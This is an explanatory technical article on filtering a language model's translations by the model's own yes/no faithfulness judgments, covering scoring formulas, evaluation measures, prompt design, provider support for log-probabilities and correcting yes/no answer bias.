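# Filtering a language model's translations by its own yes-or-no verdicts, and how reliable this is

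## What the filter does and how its success is measured

A self-critique filter keeps or discards a language model's outputs according to the same model's judgement of them. A language model is a program that continues whatever text it receives. The model first translates a passage, and is then given a new prompt containing the source, the translation and a question about whether the translation is faithful. A faithful translation preserves the meaning of the source with nothing added, lost or changed. The filter keeps the translation only if the probability the model gives to "yes" exceeds the probability of "no" by a large enough margin. The target can be another human language or a formal one, such as the code that a proof-checking program reads.

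The model might correctly translate the French sentence "Il n'a mangé que deux pommes" as "He ate only two apples". The second prompt then asks whether this translation is faithful. The model might give "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other ways to begin a reply. "Yes" is four times as probable as "no", so the filter keeps the translation. If the model had mistaken the construction for a plain negation and written "He did not eat two apples", it might have given "yes" 0.30 and "no" 0.60, and the filter would have discarded the translation.

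Two common measures express the comparison as a single number. The yes-probability is the probability of "yes" divided by the total for "yes" and "no", which gives 0.80 for the correct translation and 0.33 for the wrong one. The yes/no score is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no", which gives 1.39 and −0.69. The filter discards any translation whose yes/no score is below a chosen cut-off. A cut-off of 0 discards translations that the model rates as more likely unfaithful than faithful. A higher cut-off also discards those for which "yes" is only slightly more probable than "no".

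### Where the probabilities come from

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next, and the probabilities sum to one. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because every token gets a probability at every step, "yes" and "no" each have one after the filter's question, and the filter only needs to read those two. However, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that providers often give users only the generated text, without the probabilities.

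The translation itself also has a probability, because the model computed one for each token as it wrote. Multiplying them gives the sequence probability. For a source x and a translation made of the tokens y₁ to y_L, it is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1}, x)

where each factor takes account of everything written so far. A product of numbers below one shrinks as it grows longer. Twelve tokens at 0.9 each give 0.28, and twenty-four give 0.08, though the model was no less sure at any single step. For this reason Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, divide their sequence-level measures by length before comparing outputs.

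### Three numbers that go by the name of confidence

The sequence probability is easy to confuse with the yes/no score and with stated confidence, where the model writes out a figure such as "0.9" or a phrase such as "fairly sure". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the last two. For stated confidence, it prompts the model for the probability that the model's guess is correct, then extracts the number from the reply with a small program. For the yes/no score, it uses the labels "True" and "False" instead, prompting the model for one of the two words and dividing the probability of "True" by the total for both. This version of the score is called P(True), a name from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), who first tried it on question answering.

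A stated confidence of "0.9" is text the model generated, and it is not mathematically tied to the model's internal probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 comparison across 30 models and ten tasks, found that stated and internal confidence were, on average, only weakly associated on individual items. The association was closer on easy items and for stronger base models. Instruction-trained models often stated higher confidence, and that confidence matched their accuracy less well.

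Results about one kind of confidence therefore do not carry over to another, though the labels used in the literature make it easy to assume they do. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists P(True) among the ways a model can state its confidence, and contrasts them all with the probability of the answer itself. Vashurin and colleagues also group P(True) with stated confidence, as "reflexive" methods, but test the two separately. Earlier comparisons disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better guide, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that the result can depend on how they are measured, even for identical answers. For translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) adds another variant, in which the model rates its certainty about each word of a translation in turn. To interpret a claim about "LLM confidence", readers need to know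 which number the experimenters computed.

### Why a good translation can look improbable

The filter uses a second prompt, even though the sequence probability takes no extra computation, because a sentence has many good translations and the probability is split among them. A good translation can therefore have a low probability.

Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, tried to count a sentence's faithful translations. Their annotators took 204 Arabic and Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words, and built networks of interchangeable English phrases for each. Pooling all annotators' networks gave a median of more than 20 billion English versions per sentence. The networks were still incomplete, since turning an independent human translation into its nearest match in the network took edits amounting to 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. If a perfect model spread its probability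 evenly over 20 billion faithful versions, each would get a probability of 0.00000000005.

Real models spread probability over many translations, though not evenly. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) drew 1,000 random translations per sentence from dedicated translation systems of the time. Together, the 1,000 translations covered between 6.9% and 9.1% of the probability for English and German, and less than 1% for language pairs with little training data. Even on text similar to the system's training data, all 1,000 translations were different for 37% of the sentences translated from English into German.

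*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave the effect its name. "Computer" and "PC" may be equally correct in a sentence, but any probability given to one is unavailable to the other, and rare wordings lose the most. For example, when asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, a model can give "bathtub" so much probability that "whirlpool bath", the correct option on the list, gets very little. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) traces the problem to two features of language models. Their output probabilities must sum to one, so two correct tokens cannot both score high. Training also presents one reference text at a time, so an example containing "begin" lowers the probability of "start", and the next example may do the reverse. The model ends up dividing the probability between them.

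A model can give a word low probability because it doesn't know the right translation or because several translations would be acceptable. *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (Dinh and Niehues, 2025) gives an example of each from a speech model translating Vietnamese into English. In one, the model wrongly produced "raccoons" for "giraffes", and every candidate had low probability. In the other, the probability was low only because a comma, "like" and "such as" would all have been correct. Across the paper's eight translation tests, the correlation between sequence probability and translation quality was between 0.05 and 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, which is too weak for a filter to rely on.

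They also propose a fix that doesn't require asking the model a question. When a few tokens are much more probable than the rest, their method gives the chosen token the combined probability of the group, which raised the correlations to between 0.22 and 0.42. But if a model assigns "elephants" and "giraffes" a probability of 0.4 each, the method gives whichever is chosen a score of 0.8, although at most one of them is right.

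A sentence can be translated in many ways, but the question of whether a particular translation is faithful has only two answers, and the prompt can name both. Kadavath and colleagues likewise argue that a model has to see the options in a multiple-choice question before its probabilities mean much, since otherwise the probability is split between answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The main argument for the yes/no score is that it avoids this one known source of noise. Only experiments can show whether the model can tell a faithful translation from an unfaithful one.

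### What people filter for

Much of the demand for filtering comes from the need for training data. Good text is scarce in most languages, so developers translate it from English or generate it, and a model trained on bad translations learns their faults. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both to produce synthetic translations and to filter out faulty formatting and erroneous output. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) uses a separate language model to score each translation for fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format. *Translate-R1* (2026) translates the output back into English, runs some quick mechanical checks, and then has a judge model compare the result with the original and return SAME or DIFFERENT. A bare verdict like this is simple to use, but unlike a difference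 of probabilities, it gives the builder no threshold to adjust.

Test sets need filtering for another reason, which is that an unfaithful translation of an exam question can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, and the error affects the score of every model tested. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, an October 2026 paper, has a judge model list the errors in each translated test item and accepts only items scoring 98% or more. Rejected items have their marked passages corrected. After correction, 48.5% of these items passed, and the number of items with major or critical errors fell from 1,721 to 170. Checking the half that still fail is a good use of a human reviewer's time. Choosing what people should review is itself a use for filters, and Vashurin and colleagues describe handing uncertain outputs to a person as a safety mechanism for fields such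 as healthcare, where errors have serious consequences.

The clearest published case of the scheme described at the start of this section comes from formal mathematics. In *Don't Trust*, Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which of a model's many solutions to a maths problem were right. Their system translates the problem and the proposed answer into the language of Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. If Isabelle can verify the result, the answer counts as verified. This check is reliable only if the translation is accurate. For example, if the task is to find the positive roots of x² − 4 = 0 and the model drops the word "positive", the wrong answer, ±2, becomes provable.

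The filter prompts the model to judge whether each formal statement is a faithful translation. The prompt contains five faithful examples and five unfaithful ones, with an explanation of what went wrong in each unfaithful example. The filter discards a statement if "yes" is less likely than "no", which amounts to a cut-off of 0 on the difference between the two probabilities. In one version of the system, GPT-3.5 writes the formal statements but Minerva 62B still judges them, so the name "self-critique" fits only loosely.

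With Minerva in both roles, removing the filter lowered the share of problems solved from 31.9% to 30.0% in number theory, from 61.8% to 60.9% in algebra and from 61.0% to 58.4% in prealgebra, so the filter helped a little. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it both rejects faithful statements and misses unfaithful ones. Missing an unfaithful statement is the more serious mistake here, because the system tries ten translations of each solution and accepts the solution if any one of them goes through. A single bad translation can therefore let a wrong answer in, whereas rejecting a good one still leaves nine more chances. The change in solve rate combines all these effects, so assessing the filter itself requires other measures.

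### Measures of success

Five invented translations are enough to show most of them.

| Translation | Yes-probability | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes |
| B | 0.85 | yes |
| C | 0.70 | no |
| D | 0.60 | yes |
| E | 0.20 | no |

Precision is the share of kept translations that are faithful, and recall is the share of faithful translations that the filter keeps. With the cut-off at a yes-probability of 0.5 (a yes/no score of 0), the filter keeps A to D. Three of those four are faithful, so precision is 75%. Recall is 100% because the filter discards no faithful translations. With the cut-off at 0.8, the filter keeps only A and B, so precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 67%. Precision means little unless it is compared with the share of translations that were faithful before filtering, which is 60% here.

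Some studies instead measure what share of the *discarded* translations were really wrong. That share depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose a filter catches 80% of unfaithful translations and wrongly discards 5% of faithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it discards 240 bad and 35 good, so 87% of its rejections are correct. If only 20 are unfaithful, it discards 16 bad and 49 good, so only 25% are correct. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports this pattern for translations into Lean, another language for computer-checked proofs, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. For six of seven translation systems, between 71% and 100% of the judge's rejections were real translation errors. For two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a two-stage review confirmed only 1 of 25 and 3 of 29 rejections, respectively. The review is not fully independent, since Opus 5.5 carried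 out the first stage, including for its own translations, but the drop is very large.

Precision and recall describe a single cut-off, while AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes the whole ordering. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. The table contains six pairs of a faithful and an unfaithful translation. The faithful one scores higher in every pair except D against C, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

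AUROC depends only on how the yes-probabilities rank the translations, so halving every probability in the table would leave it at 0.83. Halving would, however, change their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match the actual frequency of right answers. Among items given 80%, for example, about 80% should turn out right. To measure calibration, Kadavath and colleagues sort predictions into ten bins of equal size, take the gap in each bin between predicted probability and observed frequency, and average the gaps. As an example with two bins, suppose ten translations have a yes-probability of 0.9 and seven are faithful, and ten others have 0.6 and six are faithful. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.1. A builder who only wants to discard the worst tenth of a data set can tolerate bad calibration, but one who promises a client that kept translations are 95%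 likely to be right needs good calibration.

All of these measures need a line between right and wrong, and translations are often somewhere in the middle. Vashurin and colleagues object that researchers have drawn the line rather arbitrarily when computing AUROC, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. They prefer the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which works with graded quality. Discard the lowest-scoring outputs step by step, record the average quality of what remains, and take the area under the resulting curve. Then compare that area with two others, one from discarding at random and one from an "oracle" that always discards the worst remaining output:

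PRR = (area for the filter − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random)

Suppose three translations have quality 90, 60 and 30. The oracle's average quality is 60, 75 and 90 after discarding none, one and two of them. Random discarding stays at 60 on average. A filter that discards the middle translation and then the worst gets 60, 60 and 90. Using the mean of each series as its area, PRR is (70 − 60) / (75 − 60), or 0.67. A perfect ordering scores 1, and a filter that discards the best translations first scores below 0.

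PRR still depends on how quality is scored. Vashurin and colleagues scored the same machine translations with two automatic metrics, COMET and AlignScore. No method of estimating uncertainty was clearly best under COMET, but methods that sample several outputs and compare their meanings were clearly best under AlignScore.

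## Putting the question and computing the score

### Writing the prompt

The prompt needs the source, the translation, a definition of "faithful" and one question. For the French example, it could read:

> A translation is faithful if it preserves the meaning of its source, with nothing added, left out or changed. Wording and word order may differ. Judge the translation, not whether the sentence is true.
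>
> French source: Il n'a mangé que deux pommes.
>
> English translation: He ate only two apples.
>
> Is the translation faithful? Answer with one word, Yes or No.

The question comes last because the filter reads the probabilities for the next token. Naming both answers and asking for one word makes this token likely to be one of those answers. The P(True) prompt of Kadavath and colleagues gets the same effect by listing "(A) True" and "(B) False" and ending mid-sentence with "The proposed answer is:", so that a label is the natural continuation. The unfinished sentence suits a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, whereas a chat model can follow the request for one word.

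The definition matters because people use "faithful" in different senses. The judging prompt in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) covers "errors, omissions, additions of unstated information, or factual distortions" and excludes style and tone, which is close to the sense needed here. But it also requires a translation to keep the literal meaning and structure of the source. By that standard, "It's pouring" is a poor translation of "Il pleut des cordes" (literally "it is raining ropes"), although it means the same thing. Someone building a corpus of natural English should leave that requirement out.

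### From token probabilities to a score

"Yes", "yes" and " yes" with a leading space are usually three different tokens, each with its own probability. They mean the same thing, so the filter adds them up. Suppose the model gives "Yes" 0.45, " Yes" 0.12 and "yes" 0.07, and gives "No" 0.20, " No" 0.04 and "no" 0.02. The totals are 0.64 for "yes" and 0.26 for "no". The two measures are then

yes-probability = p_yes / (p_yes + p_no) = 0.64 / 0.90 = 0.71

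yes/no score = ln p_yes − ln p_no = ln (0.64 / 0.26) = 0.90

where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by p_yes shows how they are related:

yes-probability = 1 / (1 + p_no / p_yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

As the score rises, e^(−score) shrinks, so the yes-probability always rises too. Both measures therefore rank any set of translations in the same order and give the same AUROC, and every cut-off on one has an exact equivalent on the other. For example, a score of 3 corresponds to a yes-probability of about 0.95.

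The yes-probability and the log-odds score behave differently near the extremes. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost identical, but their scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The difference affects averages, such as when a builder combines results from two prompts. Averaging 0.5 and 0.99 directly gives 0.75, whereas averaging their scores and converting back gives 0.91. Either method is defensible, but the cut-off has to be set on the measure the filter uses.

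Builders who run a model on their own machines may get logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total for the whole vocabulary. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024), which studied judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, normalised the logits of three answer letters in two ways. The first method exponentiates each logit and divides by the total for the three letters. With two answers and no temperature adjustment, this gives exactly the yes-probability, because the vocabulary-wide total cancels out. The second method divides each raw logit by the sum of the raw logits. It is unsuitable for a filter because adding the same number to every logit changes the result but leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 2 and 1 give 0.67 for the first answer, but adding 10 to every logit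 lowers this to 0.52. Exponentiating gives 0.73 in both cases. Where an answer has several spellings, the filter should exponentiate their logits before adding them.

Providers that return probabilities usually return them for only the few most likely tokens, and different spellings of one answer can fill the list and leave out the other answer. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report this problem with GPT-3 in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*. GPT-3's interface listed at most five tokens, and variants such as "A", " A" and "A" followed by a line break took up places in the list, so the probabilities of other options were sometimes unavailable.

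In the example above, suppose the fifth most likely token is "The", with probability 0.05. A list of the top five tokens then contains all three spellings of "yes" but only one of "no", so the score is 1.16 instead of 0.90. If no spelling of "no" is listed, the filter can still compute a minimum score. For example, if "yes" totals 0.97 and the other listed tokens total 0.02, the unlisted tokens total 0.01. The probability of "no" is then at most 0.01, so the score is at least ln 97, or about 4.6.

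The first token can also be misleading. "No errors found" is a favorable verdict that starts with "No", and "A few words are missing" starts with neither "yes" nor "no". Reading the model's full replies on a few dozen items will show whether this happens often enough to matter.

### The missing probability

The two totals in the example add up to 0.90. The remaining 0.10 belongs to replies that begin some other way, perhaps with "The", a line break or the asterisks that mark bold type. These replies may still go on to approve or reject the translation, so the remainder is not in itself a sign of doubt. If all of them approved, the total share of favourable replies would be 0.74, and if none did it would be 0.64, a majority in both cases. In general, the remainder cannot change which verdict is more likely if it is smaller than the gap between "yes" and "no", which here is 0.38.

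If "yes" totals 0.03 and "no" 0.01, the yes/no score is 1.10, higher than in the first example. But 96% of the probability is on other openings, and the share of favourable replies could be anything from 3% to 99%. The score reflects only the rare replies that open with a bare "yes" or "no", so it should not be compared with the score of a translation for which those two answers cover nearly all the probability.

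The remedy is to store p_yes + p_no with every score and, where the sum is low, check which tokens received the remaining probability. If the model tends to open with bold type or by restating the question, a firmer instruction usually helps. If the most common alternative is "Mostly", it makes sense to add its probability to p_no, because a mostly faithful translation has lost or changed something. Leaving it out would inflate the scores of translations with small faults.

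### Answer words and the number of questions

Published prompts offer the model different answer choices. Kadavath and colleagues use "True" and "False" with letters in front, and Ren and colleagues use "A) Yes" and "B) No" and read the probability of the letter. "True" and "False" are worth avoiding for translations because a faithful translation of a false sentence is itself false. If "La Terre est plate" is translated as "The Earth is flat", the label "False" could mean that the translation is wrong or that the Earth is not flat.

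Letters have fewer spellings to add up than words, and the prompt can attach a full description to each. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) does this in a prompt for judging whether an unfinished chain of reasoning will reach the right answer. "A" means confidence that it will, while "B" covers reasoning that is flawed, incomplete, contradictory or likely to go wrong. The prompt also forbids the model to continue the reasoning. Sending anything doubtful to "B" may suit a strict filter, but a neutral question with an adjustable cut-off allows strictness to be set separately from the wording. Letters also require the model to match its judgement to a label, and models can favour a letter or its position in the list. Words can carry an answer bias too, and the next section covers how to correct it. "Yes" and "no" are a reasonable default unless a small hand-checked sample shows that another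 pair separates good translations from bad ones more clearly.

The closest evidence suggests that adding a third answer, such as "neither" or "unsure", may not be a good way to catch doubtful cases. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell considerably. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely, and putting 20 solved examples in the prompt did not help. A yes/no score near 0 already indicates doubt without a third answer.

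A single overall question takes one call to the model and gives one score. Its weakness is that a translation can be unfaithful in several ways, some easier to overlook than others. If the correct translation is "He ate only two apples", then "He ate two apples" leaves out "only", "He ate only two red apples" adds a colour, and "He did not eat two apples" gets the construction wrong. Omissions need particular care because there is no word in the translation to point at. The word-by-word prompts in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* explicitly tell the model to disregard anything missing. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives completeness its own rating from 1 to 5, separate from a faithfulness rating that covers meaning, names, numbers and relations.

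When a builder asks separate questions about omission, addition and mistranslation, the lowest of the three scores is a better summary than their average, because one serious fault is enough to spoil a translation. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* applies a strict version of this rule, keeping only examples that get full marks from the judge model on all five of its criteria. Such rules also discard more good translations. If 95% of faithful translations pass each of three questions, and the judge's mistakes on each question are independent, only 86% pass all three. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, which would make the loss smaller. Separate questions are worth the extra calls when omissions are common, as they can be in long passages, or when someone will repair the rejected translations and needs to know what is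 wrong with them.

### Worked examples and earlier conversation

Worked examples are translations with the correct verdict attached, placed in the prompt before the translation to be judged. Kadavath and colleagues found that without such examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding them improved calibration much more than AUROC, so they are worth the longer prompt mainly when the builder needs good calibration.

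These experiments used base models from 2022, and current chat models may have less need of examples to understand the task. Examples still show the model how strict to be, for instance whether a dropped "only" makes a translation unfaithful. They should include both verdicts, because a one-sided set can bias the model's answers. The filter of Zhou and colleagues used five faithful and five unfaithful statements. A prompt can also include the model's other attempts at the same item, as in the experiments on question answering.

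The filter can put its question in the conversation where the model produced the translation, or start a new one. Staying in the old conversation keeps the glossary, the preceding sentences and any style instructions in view, but the model's earlier text may influence the verdict. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) measured this kind of effect in models that answer questions about images. On 200 mathematical problems, the model reasoned and answered, then did so again with all its earlier text still in the conversation. The probability of the first answer was clearly below 1, but after a single round the probabilities of later answers rose close to 1, so the model appeared almost certain.

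*Reasoning Shift* (2026) found a related effect on stated confidence. Models gave the highest rating, 99, to significantly fewer problems in the plain baseline context than in any of the other contexts tested. Neither experiment involved judging a translation, and repeating an answer differs from assessing one. The results are still a good reason to ask for the verdict in a new prompt, which takes little work because the builder can copy in the glossary and surrounding sentences. The new prompt should leave out the model's own discussion of how it arrived at the translation.

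### Reasoning before the verdict

The model can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first. Reasoning may uncover a fault that an immediate verdict misses, such as a condition lost in a long formal statement. But it also changes what the final probability measures, because the verdict now depends on the reasoning as well as the question. If the model has just written "the translation omits 'only', so the meaning has changed", it will almost certainly answer "no", even if the reasoning could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. *The Cost of Reasoning* found that this effect doesn't require the reasoning to contain the answer word for word, only to converge on a conclusion. On questions that the model got wrong, reasoning that mentioned the wrong answer more often also tended to give it a higher final probability.

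The uncertainty has moved from the last token to the choice of reasoning. In symbols, where x is the prompt and r is one possible piece of reasoning,

P(yes | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(yes | x, r)

with the sum running over everything the model might write before its verdict. Reading the final token after one run gives a single P(yes | x, r), which will usually be close to 0 or 1. Sampling several runs and averaging them estimates the whole sum. Suppose that seven runs out of ten end with "yes" at 0.99 and three end with "yes" at 0.02. Each run looks certain by itself, but the average is 0.70, a graded score that a cut-off can use.

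*FACT-E* (2026) uses a variant of this average to judge whether a chain of reasoning leads to the right answer. It asks the model N times, adds up the probabilities of a positive verdict from only the trials where the verdict was positive, and divides by N. This hardly changes the result when every run ends near 0 or 1, but it matters a good deal for intermediate probabilities. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 each time and the verdicts are sampled accordingly, the expected result is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, rather than 0.7. A filter that needs the yes-probability should average over all runs, whatever their verdicts.

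Some evidence suggests that the better default is to have the model answer without reasoning first and to use its probability of "yes" as the score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared taking a judge model's most likely rating with averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, that average is the probability of "yes". Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. With averaging, judging without prior reasoning beat judging with it in 30 of 40 cases, which fits the idea that reasoning removes useful gradations from the score.

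Those tests concerned language models as general judges, and each run with reasoning ended in a single distribution. They don't show whether averaging ten runs with reasoning, which takes many times the compute, would beat one immediate verdict. For large data sets, it is sensible to get an immediate verdict on every translation and use repeated reasoning only for those near the cut-off.

### Counting verdicts when there are no probabilities

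If a provider returns only text, the filter can send the same question K times and estimate the yes-probability as the share of "yes" among the "yes" and "no" replies. This also works for a model that always reasons before answering, and the share then averages over different chains of reasoning. Each request must start a new conversation so that earlier verdicts cannot influence later ones.

The count is subject to sampling error. If the true yes-probability is p, the standard deviation of the observed share is √(p(1 − p)/K).

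| True yes-probability | Sampling error with K = 10 | Sampling error with K = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The observed share usually falls within two standard errors of the true value, so with ten verdicts, a translation whose true value is 0.80 can easily score 0.6 or 1.0. If the filter keeps translations that score 0.7 or above, it will discard this one about 12% of the time with ten verdicts and 6% with thirty. Halving the error takes four times as many verdicts. Asking ten times about every translation, and twenty more times only when the first score is near the cut-off, takes fewer verdicts than asking thirty times about them all.

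Counting works worst near the top of the scale, where a strict filter has its cut-off. A translation with a true yes-probability of 0.90 gets ten "yes" replies out of ten 35% of the time, and then can't be distinguished from one at 0.999. At the usual 95% level, ten out of ten is compatible with a true probability as low as 0.74, and thirty out of thirty with one as low as 0.90. A unanimous count also makes the yes/no score infinite. A standard fix is to add half a verdict to both the yes and no counts, which gives a score of ln(10.5 / 0.5), or 3.0, for ten out of ten and 4.1 for thirty out of thirty.

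The sampling temperature should be 1. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program picks a token, and at 1 it leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 it doubles the score, so the yes-probability of 0.71 in the earlier example would appear as 0.86. At 0 the program always picks the most likely token, so all K answers should be identical if the model gives its verdict immediately. To estimate how often a model could answer a question correctly, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 and took the share that were correct.

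Counting verdicts also takes more computation. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which introduced a software toolkit for measuring models' uncertainty, rates the amount of computation needed for P(True) as medium. The model has to run a second time, but this run is usually faster than the first because the model writes only one token when it gives its verdict immediately. The toolkit's methods that draw many samples need a high amount of computation, and counting thirty verdicts would put the filter in that group.

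### Which providers return token probabilities

Only some APIs return log-probabilities, usually called "logprobs" in technical documentation, and access has become worse for some of the most capable models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers, and found that 23% of the reachable endpoints returned logprobs on request.

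According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for logprobs unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which switches reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so a filter that uses either of them has to count verdicts instead of using logprobs. Among older models, EvoLink's *GPT All-Model API*, a reseller's reference page, lists GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 as supporting logprobs and GPT-5.5 and 5.6 as not supporting them.

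Token probabilities may not work even where they are officially supported. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reported that GPT-5.2 and 5.4 returned a probability for the chosen token, but that requests for two or more alternatives caused server errors. The yes/no score needs the probabilities of both answers. If the API returns only 0.64 for "yes", the probability of "no" could be anywhere from 0 to 0.36.

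Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI use Claude models. The interface ignores requests for logprobs and always returns that field empty, without an error message, so a filter has to check that the numbers are there. It also allows only one reply per request, so thirty verdicts take thirty requests. Claude 4.7 and later models reject temperatures below 1, but this doesn't affect counting, which requires a temperature of 1 anyway.

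Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform would offer logprobs, in July 2025. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that logprobs had stopped working overnight. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, and was told that it was intended and that models in the 3.X series no longer return logprobs. A filter that depends on a hosted model can therefore lose its score without warning, so a builder should have a fallback ready that counts verdicts instead, with its cut-off already chosen.

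Models with downloadable weights are the most dependable choice because anyone who runs one can read the probability of every token in the vocabulary, not just those in a truncated list. Some companies that host such models also return probabilities. DeepInfra, for example, uses DeepSeek-V3 in its sample code and returns up to 20 alternatives at each position, which is normally enough to include all the common spellings of "yes" and "no".

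## Correcting a lean towards yes or no

Discarding a translation whenever "no" is more probable than "yes" is a neutral rule only if the model has no preference between the two answers. Many models have such a preference, called answer bias, which does not depend on the item they are judging. If answer bias adds 0.45 to every yes/no score, a translation on which the model is otherwise undecided scores 0.45 and passes, whereas it would fail if the bias subtracted 0.45.

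A lean towards yes or no affects borderline translations most. Adding 0.45 to the log-odds of yes raises a yes-probability of 0.50 to 0.61, but one of 0.99 only to 0.994.

### Where the lean comes from

One cause of this lean is that models tend to favour answer words that were more frequent in their training text, according to *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023). Later training as an assistant can add a tendency to agree. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) compared successive training stages of several open models. In OLMo 3.1 32B, telling the model that the user had settled on an option raised agreement with that option by 19 points before training on preferred and rejected replies, and by 42 points after it.

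The wording of the question also affects how often a model says yes. Parikh asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and tested both options so that the models' own preferences cancelled out. On average, models said "yes" to 48% of questions like "Is Luna the better choice?" The share fell to 41% for "Luna is the better choice, right?" and rose to 68% when "maybe?" replaced "right?". It was 71% for "Should I go with Luna?", perhaps because either name could be good enough. A filter that asks "Should I keep this translation?" will probably approve more translations than a filter that asks whether the translation is faithful.

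Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated models' preference for the word "yes" or "no" from their preference for the answer printed first or last in the prompt. Ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models were asked whether they approved of an action in a moral dilemma and, separately, whether they opposed it. A consistent model gives opposite answers. With "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning answered "no" to both so often that its lean was −0.91, on a scale from −1 (the strongest possible lean towards "no") to 1 (the strongest towards "yes"). Its preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and its preference for the answer printed last accounted for −0.21. The lean was largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, and it mostly disappeared when the model reasoned first.

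Worked examples in the prompt can also bias the answers. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama 3.1 8B to judge 200 answers to questions about videos, and changed only the verdicts in the prompt's four examples. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. The model accepted about 55% when two examples were "yes" and two were "no", and 58% when three of the four were "no". When three were "yes", it accepted 86%, including 66 answers that the annotators had rejected. The pattern was the same on a second data set. The study tested only one set of examples for each uneven mix, so the finding that "no" examples do no harm is tentative.

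### Which way models lean

Several studies have found that language models lean towards "no". Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested 12 downloadable models on questions with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, and all 12 answered "no" too often. The lean was usually weaker in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

A model can answer "no" too often because it favours the word or because it is reluctant to approve things. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether using a humidifier is a wise choice in a very dry room. Of the 21 models whose lean they could estimate well, 18 answered "yes" less often than they should have. To separate the two causes, the researchers asked 16 models the reverse, for example whether using the tool was a mistake. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B also mostly answered "no"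 to this, so they were favouring the word. Three Gemma models, phi-4 and Mistral-24B answered "yes" to between 75% and 90% of the questions about whether the action was unwise or a mistake, so they were reluctant to approve. A correction for answer bias should remove a preference for a word, but a model that is too strict needs a lower cut-off.

The difference affects how to read *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025). Braun gave five models questions about legal texts, first with two named options and then in yes/no form, with "no" standing for the second option. In English, the yes/no form increased choices of the second option by 31% to 203%. Braun also asked whether the model *disagreed* with the first option, so that "no" meant accepting it. Braun concluded that models favour "no" whatever it means.

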